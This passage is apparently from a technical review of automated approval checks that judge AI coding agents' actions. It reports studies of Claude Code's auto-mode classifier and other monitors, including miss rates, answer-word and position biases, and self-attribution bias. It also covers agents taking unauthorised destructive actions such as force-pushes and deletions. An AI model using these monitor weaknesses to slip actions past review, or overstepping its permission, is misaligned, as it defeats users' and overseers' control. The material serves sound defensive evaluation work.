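Jain and colleagues reduce this fragility by modelling all the judges and feedback writers together. They estimate 42 unknown rates from 196 observed pass rates and penalise estimates that stray from the human-labelled values. Without any labelled data, the largest error in the estimated share of valid items was 15.8 percentage points. With one writer's feedback labelled, the method matched the best voting rule. With five writers' feedback labelled, the largest error was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the veto and 17.6 for the worst single judge.

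The regression does not identify which items are bad, so it cannot be used to decide whether a particular deletion should run. A developer could use the same approach to estimate how often an agent proposes harmful actions, provided that the reviewer's error rates on labelled test cases also hold in ordinary use. Jain and colleagues similarly assume that a judge's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the feedback, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

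*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends always correcting judge scores with a small human-labelled sample. Its simulations show that even a judge in "almost perfect" agreement with people can make equally good systems appear to differ.

### Anthropic's tests of its own check

Claude Code's check now affects many actions. Auto mode, which uses the check, is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

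The full two-stage check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary traffic and missed 17% of overeager actions. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The check missed about nine of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to unauthorised places, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

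In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not authorised a force-push, which can overwrite the history on a shared server. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

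In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of the automated check with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the automated check blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

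| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Anthropic counted 800 commands that only the check stopped and six that only the tester stopped, so adding a human reviewer to the check would have caught just six more. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat.

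The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a careless approval could not damage anything of theirs. Developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for this comparison, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-block rate in the March post came from other traffic and an earlier version of the check.

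Evidence from real use is consistent with this but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

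Outside firms tested the check against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, supplied synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, some of which Anthropic had seen beforehand. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the stronger check caught about half of those the original check had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

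Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude agents through planted instructions. None succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks turned off. The agents' own resistance therefore explains nearly all of the result, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check judges actions.

### Ambiguous permission

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the Claude Code check on cases chosen to be difficult in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for maintenance work, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each request made the user's goal clear but left some doubt about the target, the number of things affected or the level of risk. The agent responded with 253 actions that changed something, and the system let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's permission (95% confidence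 interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Part of that figure comes from file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier and made up 36.8% of the actions. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the raw counts. The system caught 27 unauthorised actions and missed 115, and it blocked 22 authorised actions and allowed 89. Together with the percentages, these counts imply that the classifier judged 91 unauthorised actions and approved 64 (70.3%), and judged 69 authorised actions and approved 47 (68.1%).

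The classifier thus approved unauthorised actions about as often as authorised ones. Its *d′* on these cases was −0.06, practically zero. Making it stricter would have blocked more actions of both kinds without improving its ability to tell them apart.

The check apparently responded more to how dangerous an action looked than to whether the user had permitted it. Machine Heart reports that false blocks rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones, and that misses fell from 94.4% to 77.6% as the requests covered more objects. This pattern agrees with Anthropic's account of a classifier that detects danger but misjudges whether the user consented.

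The 81% figure is consistent with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues built their cases around unclear boundaries, while Anthropic collected its cases from ordinary work. The researchers also had to use judgement to decide what an ambiguous request permitted. According to Machine Heart, Claude Opus labelled the actions and people verified the labels. The test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

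### High interception, little safety

A reviewer can catch most of the violations it looks for without making the agent's completed tasks much safer. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer. The agents could change bookings and orders but had to follow written rules, such as confirming a customer's identity first.

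The researchers compared an agent with no reviewer, an agent with a verifier, and an agent with a verifier that was given the company's rules. The verifier answered "APPROVE" or "REJECT" with a reason, and the agent could then revise its proposal. After three rejections in one turn, the software accepted the latest proposal anyway. Each run used either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B for every role, so the agent and its verifier were always the same model.

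With GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, though the paper's conclusion gives this figure as a share of episodes. When the verifier had the rules, the agent still completed its task while breaking a rule in 20.9% of conversations, compared with 21.2% without a verifier. It completed the task without breaking a rule in only 0.6%. With GLM-4-9B in the airline tasks, completions that broke a rule fell from 28.0% to 20.7%.

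Automatic acceptance after three rejections explains very little of this, since it happened in only 28 conversations. A more important problem was that agents invented customer or order details, which an audit found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. The verifier's printed instructions required it to approve searches for a customer's account, so a search using an invented name could pass under that rule. The 94.1% probably describes the violations the verifier was set up to recognise, not all those the audit counted.

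Sah and colleagues do not report a false-block rate, but they mention that verifiers sometimes failed to distinguish permitted identity checks from actions that change data. Correct rejections usually did not lead to a completed task either. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and repeated itself or stalled. The versions with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Both models are small, and a more capable agent might recover more often.

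### Showing the reviewer what a command does

A shell command may run a script whose contents do not appear in the command. For instance, "make clean" might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a check called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before the reviewer decides whether to allow it. Caper gives the reviewer a short report of the files changed, the sensitive files read and any attempts to use the network. If the reviewer allows the command, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

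To test the idea, the researchers made 102 tasks in which a tool did what the user asked but also deleted or overwrote an unrelated file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the command that completed the task in the safe version counted as a false block. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewer was GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how the information given to the reviewer affected the results.

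| Information given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the reviewer more of the conversation reduced harm but made false blocks more common. Giving it predictions of what the command would do reduced harm further, but false blocks didn't fall, because the reviewer was still uncertain. Giving it the command's observed effects reduced both harm and false blocks. The reviewer then blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in only 1.0% of their safe twins.

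Observed effects alone were enough for this test. When the reviewer received only the command and the report, 1.0% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and no safe twin was blocked. But the harmful tools always damaged something the user had not mentioned, and a reviewer that did not know the request could not recognise a deletion the user wanted.

Existing checks that read only text did badly on the same tasks. TS-Guard, a model that scores the risk of tool calls, blocked 38.9% of the commands it checked but stopped the harmful command in only 8.8% of dangerous tasks. It also blocked 8.8% of the safe twins. With TS-Guard in place, 94.1% of dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no check. This increase may have occurred because TS-Guard blocked commands that the agent would have used to inspect the tool first, though the paper does not test that explanation.

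Wu and colleagues also used SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks with a wider range of harms. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without a check, in 14.8% to 18.8% with checks that read text, and in 6.7% with Caper. With Caper, the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks, down from 57.4% without a check, and it refused or stopped to ask the user more often. SABER has no safe twins, so the results don't show how many of those refusals were unnecessary.

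Running a command in advance has limits. A system can restore deleted files in its own copy but cannot recall a sent message, so Caper disables outside network access during the trial. A tool might also behave differently the next time it runs. Neither set of tasks included an attacker trying to exploit this.

### What a miss reveals about its cause

Four tests of the Claude Code check have produced very different results. The test in the last row of the table below used GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of Anthropic's own model, so it tested the product's rules and prompts with a different reviewer.

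| Source | Type of case | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Overeager actions and employee traffic | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous planted commands | 89% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous permission, classifier only | 29.7% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Wu and colleagues | Harm hidden inside a tool | 3.9% of 102 | 3.9% of 102 |

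The check did best when the command itself looked dangerous. It could not distinguish harmful from harmless cases when the difference lay in an unclear permission or in code it had no access to. A single miss rate for the check would therefore be hard to interpret without a description of the cases.

A reviewer may miss a harmful action because it leans toward approval, lacks information or judges badly. Results on the safe twins can distinguish missing information from poor judgement. GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 61.8% of the twins when it had only the conversation and the command, but 1.0% when it also had the observed effects. The model and its instructions stayed the same, so most of those false blocks came from missing information. When Wu and colleagues gave two models the complete tool code and file changes, both classified every task correctly in all 1,224 calls, so the cases were easy to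 judge with the facts available.

A weaker reviewer gave a different result. Showing it the observed effects reduced its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The reviewer had the relevant facts and still let harm through, perhaps because it misunderstood the report or set too low a bar for safety.

The causes of the misses are harder to separate in the other tests. Anthropic's inspection of individual misses suggests that the classifier judged consent poorly, but the inspection relies on the classifier's written reasoning, which may not show why it reached a verdict. The classifier in Ji and colleagues' test could not see the results of earlier tool calls, so some of its misses may have come from a lack of information. That explanation is less likely for Jain and colleagues' test, because their judges had the student's code and the test results.

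The same model can also be very strict under uncertainty in one check and very lenient in another. When the harm was hidden, GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 61.8% of the safe twins under Caper's instructions and 3.9% inside Claude Code's check. The two systems differ in their prompts, the information they pass on and the commands they review, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the gap.

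None of these studies tested the same action with opposite questions, so they can't separate a bias toward answering "yes" from ordinary leniency. In the first stage of Claude Code's classifier, "yes" means block, so a bias toward "yes" could not explain that stage's misses.

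## Testing a check for bias in its answers

A flip pair can show that a reviewer's decision changes with the question, but not why. As Huang points out, a yes-or-no answer combines three things. A reviewer that answers "yes" to "Should it run? Answer yes or no" has approved the action, used the word "yes" and picked the option printed first. It could be biased toward any of these.

Each cause needs a different fix. If the reviewer favours the first option, the developer can vary the order. If it favours the word "yes", different answer words may help. Neither change helps if the reviewer prefers the affirmative verdict however the prompt labels it. Huang calls this "verdict attachment".

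Huang's method varies these features independently. He ran it on 20 moral dilemmas with ten models, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and collected 1.35 million answers. A developer can use the same procedure on tool calls, but Huang's figures may not apply to them because he tested only dilemmas.

### A reference without "yes" or "no"

Huang first estimates each model's judgment of a dilemma from ratings, which he calls a graded ruler. The model rates how acceptable a course of action is, in a new conversation each time. The prompts vary in the top of the scale (10 or 100), the meaning of its low end ("unacceptable" or "acceptable"), the question (whether the course is acceptable, whether it is right, or whether one should take it), and the course being rated (the action or its alternative). This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 prompts.

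After converting every rating to a number between 0 and 1, Huang calculates

stance θ = average rating of the action − average rating of the alternative

A stance of 1 means complete support for the action, −1 means complete support for the alternative, and 0 means equal support for both. For a command that deletes a branch, the alternative would be to leave the branch in place.

Equivalent versions of the rating prompt gave similar results, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale two units long, depending on the configuration. In the median configuration, about 90% of that spread came from the form of the prompt and the rest from random variation between repeated answers. A developer would therefore learn more by asking in several forms than by repeating one form many times.

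Ratings could have their own biases, so they aren't a perfect standard. But the stances derived from them agree closely with the decisions the same models wrote in free text.

### Separating the word from its position

The next step needs four yes-or-no prompts, which combine two opposite questions with two printed orders. Let *d*₁ be the yes-lean when the prompt prints "yes" before "no", and *d*₂ the yes-lean when it prints "no" first. Then

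position term = ½ (*d*₁ − *d*₂)

word term = ½ (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

The two terms add up to *d*₁, the yes-lean in the conventional order. A positive position term means a bias toward the option printed first, and a positive word term means a bias toward "yes".

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent proposes `git push origin --delete feature-login`. The command would delete a branch from the shared server, and nobody has changed it for four months. The developer shows the reviewer these facts with four different endings and runs each prompt many times. The rates in this example are invented.

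| Ending of the prompt | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Should it run? Answer yes or no. | 75% |
| Should it be blocked? Answer yes or no. | 55% |
| Should it run? Answer no or yes. | 65% |
| Should it be blocked? Answer no or yes. | 45% |

The yes-lean is 0.75 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.30 with "yes" first and 0.65 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.10 with "no" first, so the position term is 0.10 and the word term is 0.20. If the developer just put "no" first, the lean would fall to 0.10, but only because the pull toward the first option would then partly offset the pull toward "yes".

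The word term still mixes two possible causes, because in all four prompts the word "yes" also gives the affirmative verdict.

### Eight prompts with neutral labels

Huang has the model answer with letters to separate its verdict from the word "yes". Each prompt specifies which letter means "yes", and Huang varies the question, the assignment of letters and the printed order. This gives eight prompts for the branch deletion, and their rates are again invented.

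| Ending of the prompt | Share of answers meaning "yes" |
|---|---|
| Should it run? Answer A for yes or B for no. | 76% |
| Should it run? Answer B for no or A for yes. | 72% |
| Should it run? Answer B for yes or A for no. | 68% |
| Should it run? Answer A for no or B for yes. | 64% |
| Should it be blocked? Answer A for yes or B for no. | 56% |
| Should it be blocked? Answer B for no or A for yes. | 52% |
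| Should it be blocked? Answer B for yes or A for no. | 48% |
| Should it be blocked? Answer A for no or B for yes. | 44% |

Each component comes from averaging the eight rates in a different way:

- **Verdict attachment.** The average of all eight rates is 60%, so verdict attachment is 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. A consistent reviewer without this preference would average 50%, because a "yes" to one question implies a "no" to the other.
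- **Stance.** The reviewer affirmed 70% of the time when asked whether to run the command and 50% when asked whether to block it. The difference, 0.20, is a mild preference for running it.
- **Label pull.** The average is 64% when A means "yes" and 56% when B does, which gives a pull of 0.08 toward the letter A.
- **Position pull.** The average is 62% when the "yes" option comes first and 58% when it comes second, which gives a pull of 0.04 toward the first option.

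Verdict attachment is the lean toward "yes" that remains when letters replace the answer words and the letter assignments and printed order are balanced. In this example it equals the word term from the yes-or-no prompts, so replacing "yes" and "no" with letters would not remove the lean. If verdict attachment were close to zero, the word "yes" would be the more likely cause.

The separation isn't perfect, because the prompt still explains each letter with "yes" or "no". Huang repeated the experiment with other labels, including digits and plus and minus signs, to check that his results did not depend on the letters.

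### What the ten models did

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the yes-lean furthest from zero, at −0.91. This means that its two rates of "yes" add up to 9%, so it answered "no" to almost everything. Of the −0.91, −0.70 was a pull toward the word "no" and −0.21 was a pull toward the option printed last. These figures imply a yes-lean of −0.48 with "no" printed first. Verdict attachment was +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. These estimates are less certain than they look, because only 43% of the planned sets of prompts produced a complete set of readable answers.

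GPT-5.6 Luna, the reviewer in Caper, gave the opposite result. Without reasoning it had a yes-lean of −0.08, which could be due to chance, so it would pass a test with a flip pair. But its verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.58). When it answered with letters, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time instead of 50%. The figure was almost the same with digits and signs.

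Huang concludes that a balanced yes-or-no test can pass a model with a large hidden preference. If a deployed check always asks a plain yes-or-no question, its decisions reflect the combined effect of word, position and verdict, which was close to zero for Luna. The hidden preference would matter if a developer measured the lean with "yes" and "no" and later switched the answers to letters. A developer should therefore test the flip pair in the format the check uses, and run the eight prompts when looking for the cause of a lean or before changing the format.

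Verdict attachment also depends on how the two questions oppose each other. Huang's main experiment changed one word, from "approve" to "oppose". He then reran it on three configurations, using questions about opposite courses of action, similar to "Should the agent delete the branch?" and "Should the agent keep the branch?" Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while Luna's word term moved from −0.03 to −0.29. Switching between "run" and "block" is more like the one-word change, but a developer would have to measure whether it gives similar results.

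All 23 configurations showed some bias, with at least one component whose 95% interval excluded zero. Twenty still had such a component after Huang corrected for the number of comparisons and ignored components of 0.05 or less. Newer models were not consistently better. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, a 2026 paper on a different kind of question, also found that some current models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no".

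### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answers reduced the largest biases but did not remove every component of bias. The table shows Huang's results for four models at different reasoning settings. Verdict attachment is the value measured with the letters A and B.

| Model and reasoning setting | Yes-lean, "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
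| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5, none | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
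| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.07 | +0.22 |

Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting had only small components. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no yes-lean without reasoning but developed one with it. Luna's yes-lean hardly changed, but its verdict attachment fell by half, an improvement that a flip pair would have missed. Maximum reasoning nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4.6's position term but barely changed its word term.

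A model may not reason even when reasoning is turned on. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls and Luna produced none on 60.5%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. A developer who tests a check "with reasoning" should record how many reasoning tokens the model used, since short approval questions may trigger very little reasoning.

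### Why borderline cases matter

A pull toward one answer changes few decisions when the reviewer's judgment is strong. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) that rises from 0 to 1. If the reviewer's stance on an action is θ, its probability of approving is

σ((θ + *m*)/*s*) when "yes" means approval

σ((θ − *m*)/*s*) when "no" means approval

The first parameter, *m*, is the size of the pull, measured in the same units as the stance. It is positive when the pull is towards "yes" and negative when it is towards "no". The second parameter, *s*, describes how decisively the model switches from rejecting to approving as the stance passes zero. The switch is abrupt when *s* is small and gradual when *s* is large.

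For the word "no" in Claude Opus 5 without reasoning, Huang estimates *m* = −0.229 and *s* = 0.218. At a stance of zero, the formula gives a 26% chance of endorsing the action when that means answering "yes" and 74% when it means answering "no", a difference of 48 percentage points. At a stance of 0.8, the chances are 93% and 99%, a difference of six points. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but it has little effect on the answers when the stance is clear.

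An average yes-lean close to zero can therefore mean that a model has little bias or that the test failed to reveal it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 of 18 dilemmas close to a tie, so a strong bias toward either word would probably have been visible. Gemini 3 Flash also had an average near zero, but only three of its dilemmas were close to a tie, and the fitted curve suggests a bias toward "no" partly offset by one toward the first option. A biased reviewer could similarly pass a test made up of obviously safe and obviously dangerous commands.

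Huang also tested the curve on new dilemmas, using the values already fitted for Claude Haiku 4.5 to predict its answers to ten of them, five about AI. The predicted word term was −0.44 and the observed one −0.49. The predicted position term was −0.37 and the observed one −0.32. However, predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and the old average predicted the position term better than the curve did. The curve helps explain why borderline cases matter, but it isn't accurate enough to correct individual verdicts.

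### Choosing the actions and scoring the answers

A useful test set for an approval check needs three kinds of action. Clearly harmful actions show how often the check wrongly approves, clearly harmless ones show how often it wrongly blocks, and borderline ones show how much it leans toward yes. The developer can find borderline actions by using graded ratings or by looking for commands on which human reviewers disagree. Choosing actions because the two wordings of the question already produce conflicting answers would exaggerate the lean.

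*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* scores a simple baseline by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and one on questions whose correct answer is "no", so that a high average can't hide a bias toward one answer. A developer could score an approval check the same way, by the lower of its accuracy on harmful actions and its accuracy on harmless ones.

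The developer also has to decide what to do with answers the software can't read. Huang's strict reading rule rejected 2,400 of the 6,912 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning. All but one were clear to a person, but the model had put the answer word in bold with a full stop inside the formatting. The share of readable answers also varied from 44% to 78% depending on the question and the printed order, so discarding the rest could distort the comparison. In a live check, software that treats an unreadable answer as a refusal would block harmless work, while software that treats it as an approval would let the action run unchecked.

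### Testing paired answers

Both questions in a flip pair are about the same action, so the results are not independent samples. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes, uses only the actions where the two questions led to different decisions. In this invented example, a developer tests 200 borderline actions with both questions and records each decision.

| | "Should it be blocked?" allows it | "Should it be blocked?" blocks it |
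|---|---|---|
| "Should it run?" allows it | 96 | 24 |
| "Should it run?" blocks it | 8 | 72 |

The reviewer answered "yes" to both questions about 24 actions and "no" to both about eight. The yes-lean is (24 − 8)/200 = 0.08. If the reviewer had no lean, each of the 32 conflicts would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would then occur only 0.7% of the time. With larger numbers, the developer can use the approximation

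χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

where *b* and *c* are the two counts of conflicts and χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Here it equals 8.0.

With an ordinary test, the developer would compare approval rates of 60% and 52% as if they came from different sets of actions. The probability of so large a difference without any bias would come out at about 11%, and the developer might wrongly dismiss the bias as chance.

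McNemar's test detects only a net lean toward "yes" or "no". A reviewer that answered "yes" to both questions about 30 actions and "no" to both about another 30 would show no net lean, even though its decisions depended on the wording in 60 cases. The developer should also report the total number of conflicts.

### How many cases are enough

The number of actions a developer needs to test depends on how often the two wordings conflict. If three quarters of the conflicts lean the same way, the developer needs about 29 conflicts for an 80% chance of detecting the lean at the usual 5% significance level. If the wordings conflict on 16% of borderline actions, as in the example, that means testing about 180 actions. If they conflict on 1% of routine actions, it means testing about 2,900.

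Repeating a prompt doesn't replace testing more actions. Despite the 1.35 million answers, Huang's confidence intervals are based on at most 18 dilemmas, because answers about the same dilemma tend to be similar. Ten similar branch deletions likewise provide little more evidence than one. If the developer runs each action several times, the analysis should count each action, not each run, as one data point.

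Clearly harmful cases raise a different problem, because a small test can produce no misses by luck. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a check catches all 60 harmful cases in a test, *p* is 4.9%, so the check could still let through about one harmful action in 20. One miss would raise this limit to nearly 8%. The developer would need 299 harmful cases and no misses to lower it to 1%. These limits hold only for actions like those in the test.

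### Retesting after an update

The test needs repeating when the model version or prompt changes, and behaviour sometimes changes even when neither does. Anthropic says that the model behind an identifier is fixed, but that the software serving it may change and cause minor differences. Huang compared matched answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026. One measure of the effect of printed order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the yes-lean on the same prompts stayed at −0.273. The change in the order effect was measured on only 11 groups of prompts, so its size is uncertain. By August, the model had also stopped reasoning at the low setting, where it had reasoned on 59% of runs in June, and had begun refusing to answer two dilemmas about a vet.

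A developer can detect such changes by giving the reviewer the same set of actions at intervals and using McNemar's test to compare the old and new decisions on each action. Some answers will change by chance, so the developer first needs to know how often an unchanged reviewer gives the same answer again. When Huang resent identical prompts days or weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and Luna 85.6%. At Luna's rate, about 29 of 200 decisions would change without any update. Luna's average stance barely moved, so changes in both directions had mostly cancelled out.

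The retest should use the same software as the live check. Huang found that Claude's command-line client adds a 17,766-character system prompt and descriptions of 30 tools by default, so a reviewer called through it receives much more than the developer's question.

### Correcting the answer probabilities

Before a model outputs "yes" or "no", it assigns a probability to each. A developer who can see these probabilities can try to correct them for bias toward one answer. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed estimating this bias by replacing the input with something meaningless, such as "N/A". The correction divides each answer's probability on the real input by its probability on the meaningless one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

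For example, a reviewer might give "yes" a probability of 60% when the command is just "N/A", and 55% for the branch deletion. The corrected probability is

(0.55/0.60) / (0.55/0.60 + 0.45/0.40) = 0.45

so the verdict changes from "yes" to "no". The difficulty is that a careful reviewer has good reason to reject a command it can't identify. The correction would mistake that caution for a bias toward "no" and make the check more lenient.

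Later methods use more realistic inputs. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. For an approval check, these could be fragments of commands. *Batch Calibration* (2023) averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs, because meaningless text can give a poor estimate of the bias when a task's inputs contain several sentences.

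Using ordinary traffic for such a batch would be a serious mistake in an approval check, because the average probability of "yes" would reflect how common harmless actions are as well as any bias. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a good reviewer's average probability of "yes" to "Should it run?" might be 97%. Dividing by that average would turn a 95% "yes" into a 37% "yes" and block the action.

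Bhatt and Ivanova (*RBCorr*, 2026) avoid this problem by using a labelled set with equal numbers of each correct answer. For each possible answer, they average its log probability over the set, then subtract that average from its log probability on each new question. About 100 labelled questions were enough for a stable correction. In tests on 12 open-weight models, the largest reported gain was for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on reading-comprehension questions rose from 59.0% to 87.9%. The version trained to follow instructions had less bias to remove, and its accuracy rose only 2.1 points from 86.6%.

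The correction rarely worked outside the conditions in which it was estimated. A transfer counted as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. By that standard, 10% of transfers to another model succeeded, as did 10% of transfers to another prompt format and 22% of transfers to another set of questions. For an approval check, a new reviewer or a reworded prompt would require a new set of labelled actions to re-estimate the correction.

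Developers who see only the answer text can vary the labels instead. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) found that swapping the meanings of A and B had a large effect on the probability of the same answer, and assigned the letters at random so that this effect would average out. That works for a score over many questions, but in an approval check it would only make the error unpredictable, and a harmful command could still pass because of which letter meant approval. Developers could protect individual decisions by asking about each action with both assignments and sending conflicting answers to a person, though this would require a second model call for each action.

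None of these corrections makes the reviewer better at recognising harm. With two possible answers, subtracting a fixed amount from each answer's log-probability shifts every action's score equally, which moves the criterion but keeps the actions in the same order. A reviewer that gives a dangerous deletion a higher probability of "yes" than a safe one will still do so after the correction.

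## How the presentation of a call changes the verdict

A reviewer can give different verdicts on the same action depending on how the action is presented. A command might appear as part of a user's message, as something the reviewer wrote, or as the plan the agent will follow unless someone objects. In tests on code and tool use, models often judged an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The evidence that models favour a proposed call because it is the default is weaker, because the experiments on defaults used shopping, games and everyday choices.

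### Asking a model about its own action

The easiest way to build an approval check is to have the software add a follow-up question, such as "How risky is this?", to the same conversation after the agent writes a command. This also takes little extra computation, because the software can reuse the processing that the model has already done on the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how this setup biases the verdict.

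The researchers asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions presented in three ways. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the second, it appeared as the assistant's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model wrote the action and rated it in a single reply. The newest of the models was released in August 2025.

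The researchers used four main datasets. In the first, models fixed software bugs, and automated tests showed whether each fix worked. In the second, they planted comments in the code that encouraged security flaws, and kept only the patches in which the model followed those comments. In the third, a model was in charge of a company's email and could leak confidential documents. The fourth consisted of 200 written computer-use situations, half of them about phishing or scam emails. The tested models had not produced any of the actions in this fourth dataset.

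When the model rated the bug fixes in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly. The ratings separated them less well when the model rated each patch in the conversation where it had written the patch. The measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

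| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Approximate *d′* | Faulty patches accepted if 5% of working ones are rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 3.29 | 5% |
| Later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 | 1.99 | 37% |
| Same reply | 0.89 | 1.73 | 46% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published AUROCs using *d′* = √2 × *z*(AUROC), which holds if the ratings of working and faulty patches follow normal distributions of equal width. Real ratings on a ten-point scale won't fit that assumption well, so the percentages are rough, but a drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.92 clearly matters more than it appears to.

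AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If self-attribution had raised every rating by one point, the AUROC would have stayed the same and a stricter threshold would have solved the problem. But GPT-5's ratings of its faulty code rose more than its ratings of its working code, perhaps because the scale ends at 10 and the ratings of working code had less room to rise. Whatever the reason, a stricter threshold could not restore GPT-5's lost ability to tell the two apart.

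For the patches with planted security flaws, the researchers also asked whether to approve the change, with options such as approve, block and escalate. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times more likely. Every patch in this test was unsafe, so the result shows that false approvals rose, but not whether safe patches also became more likely to be approved. A bias toward the word "yes" cannot explain the result, because "yes" was not an option.

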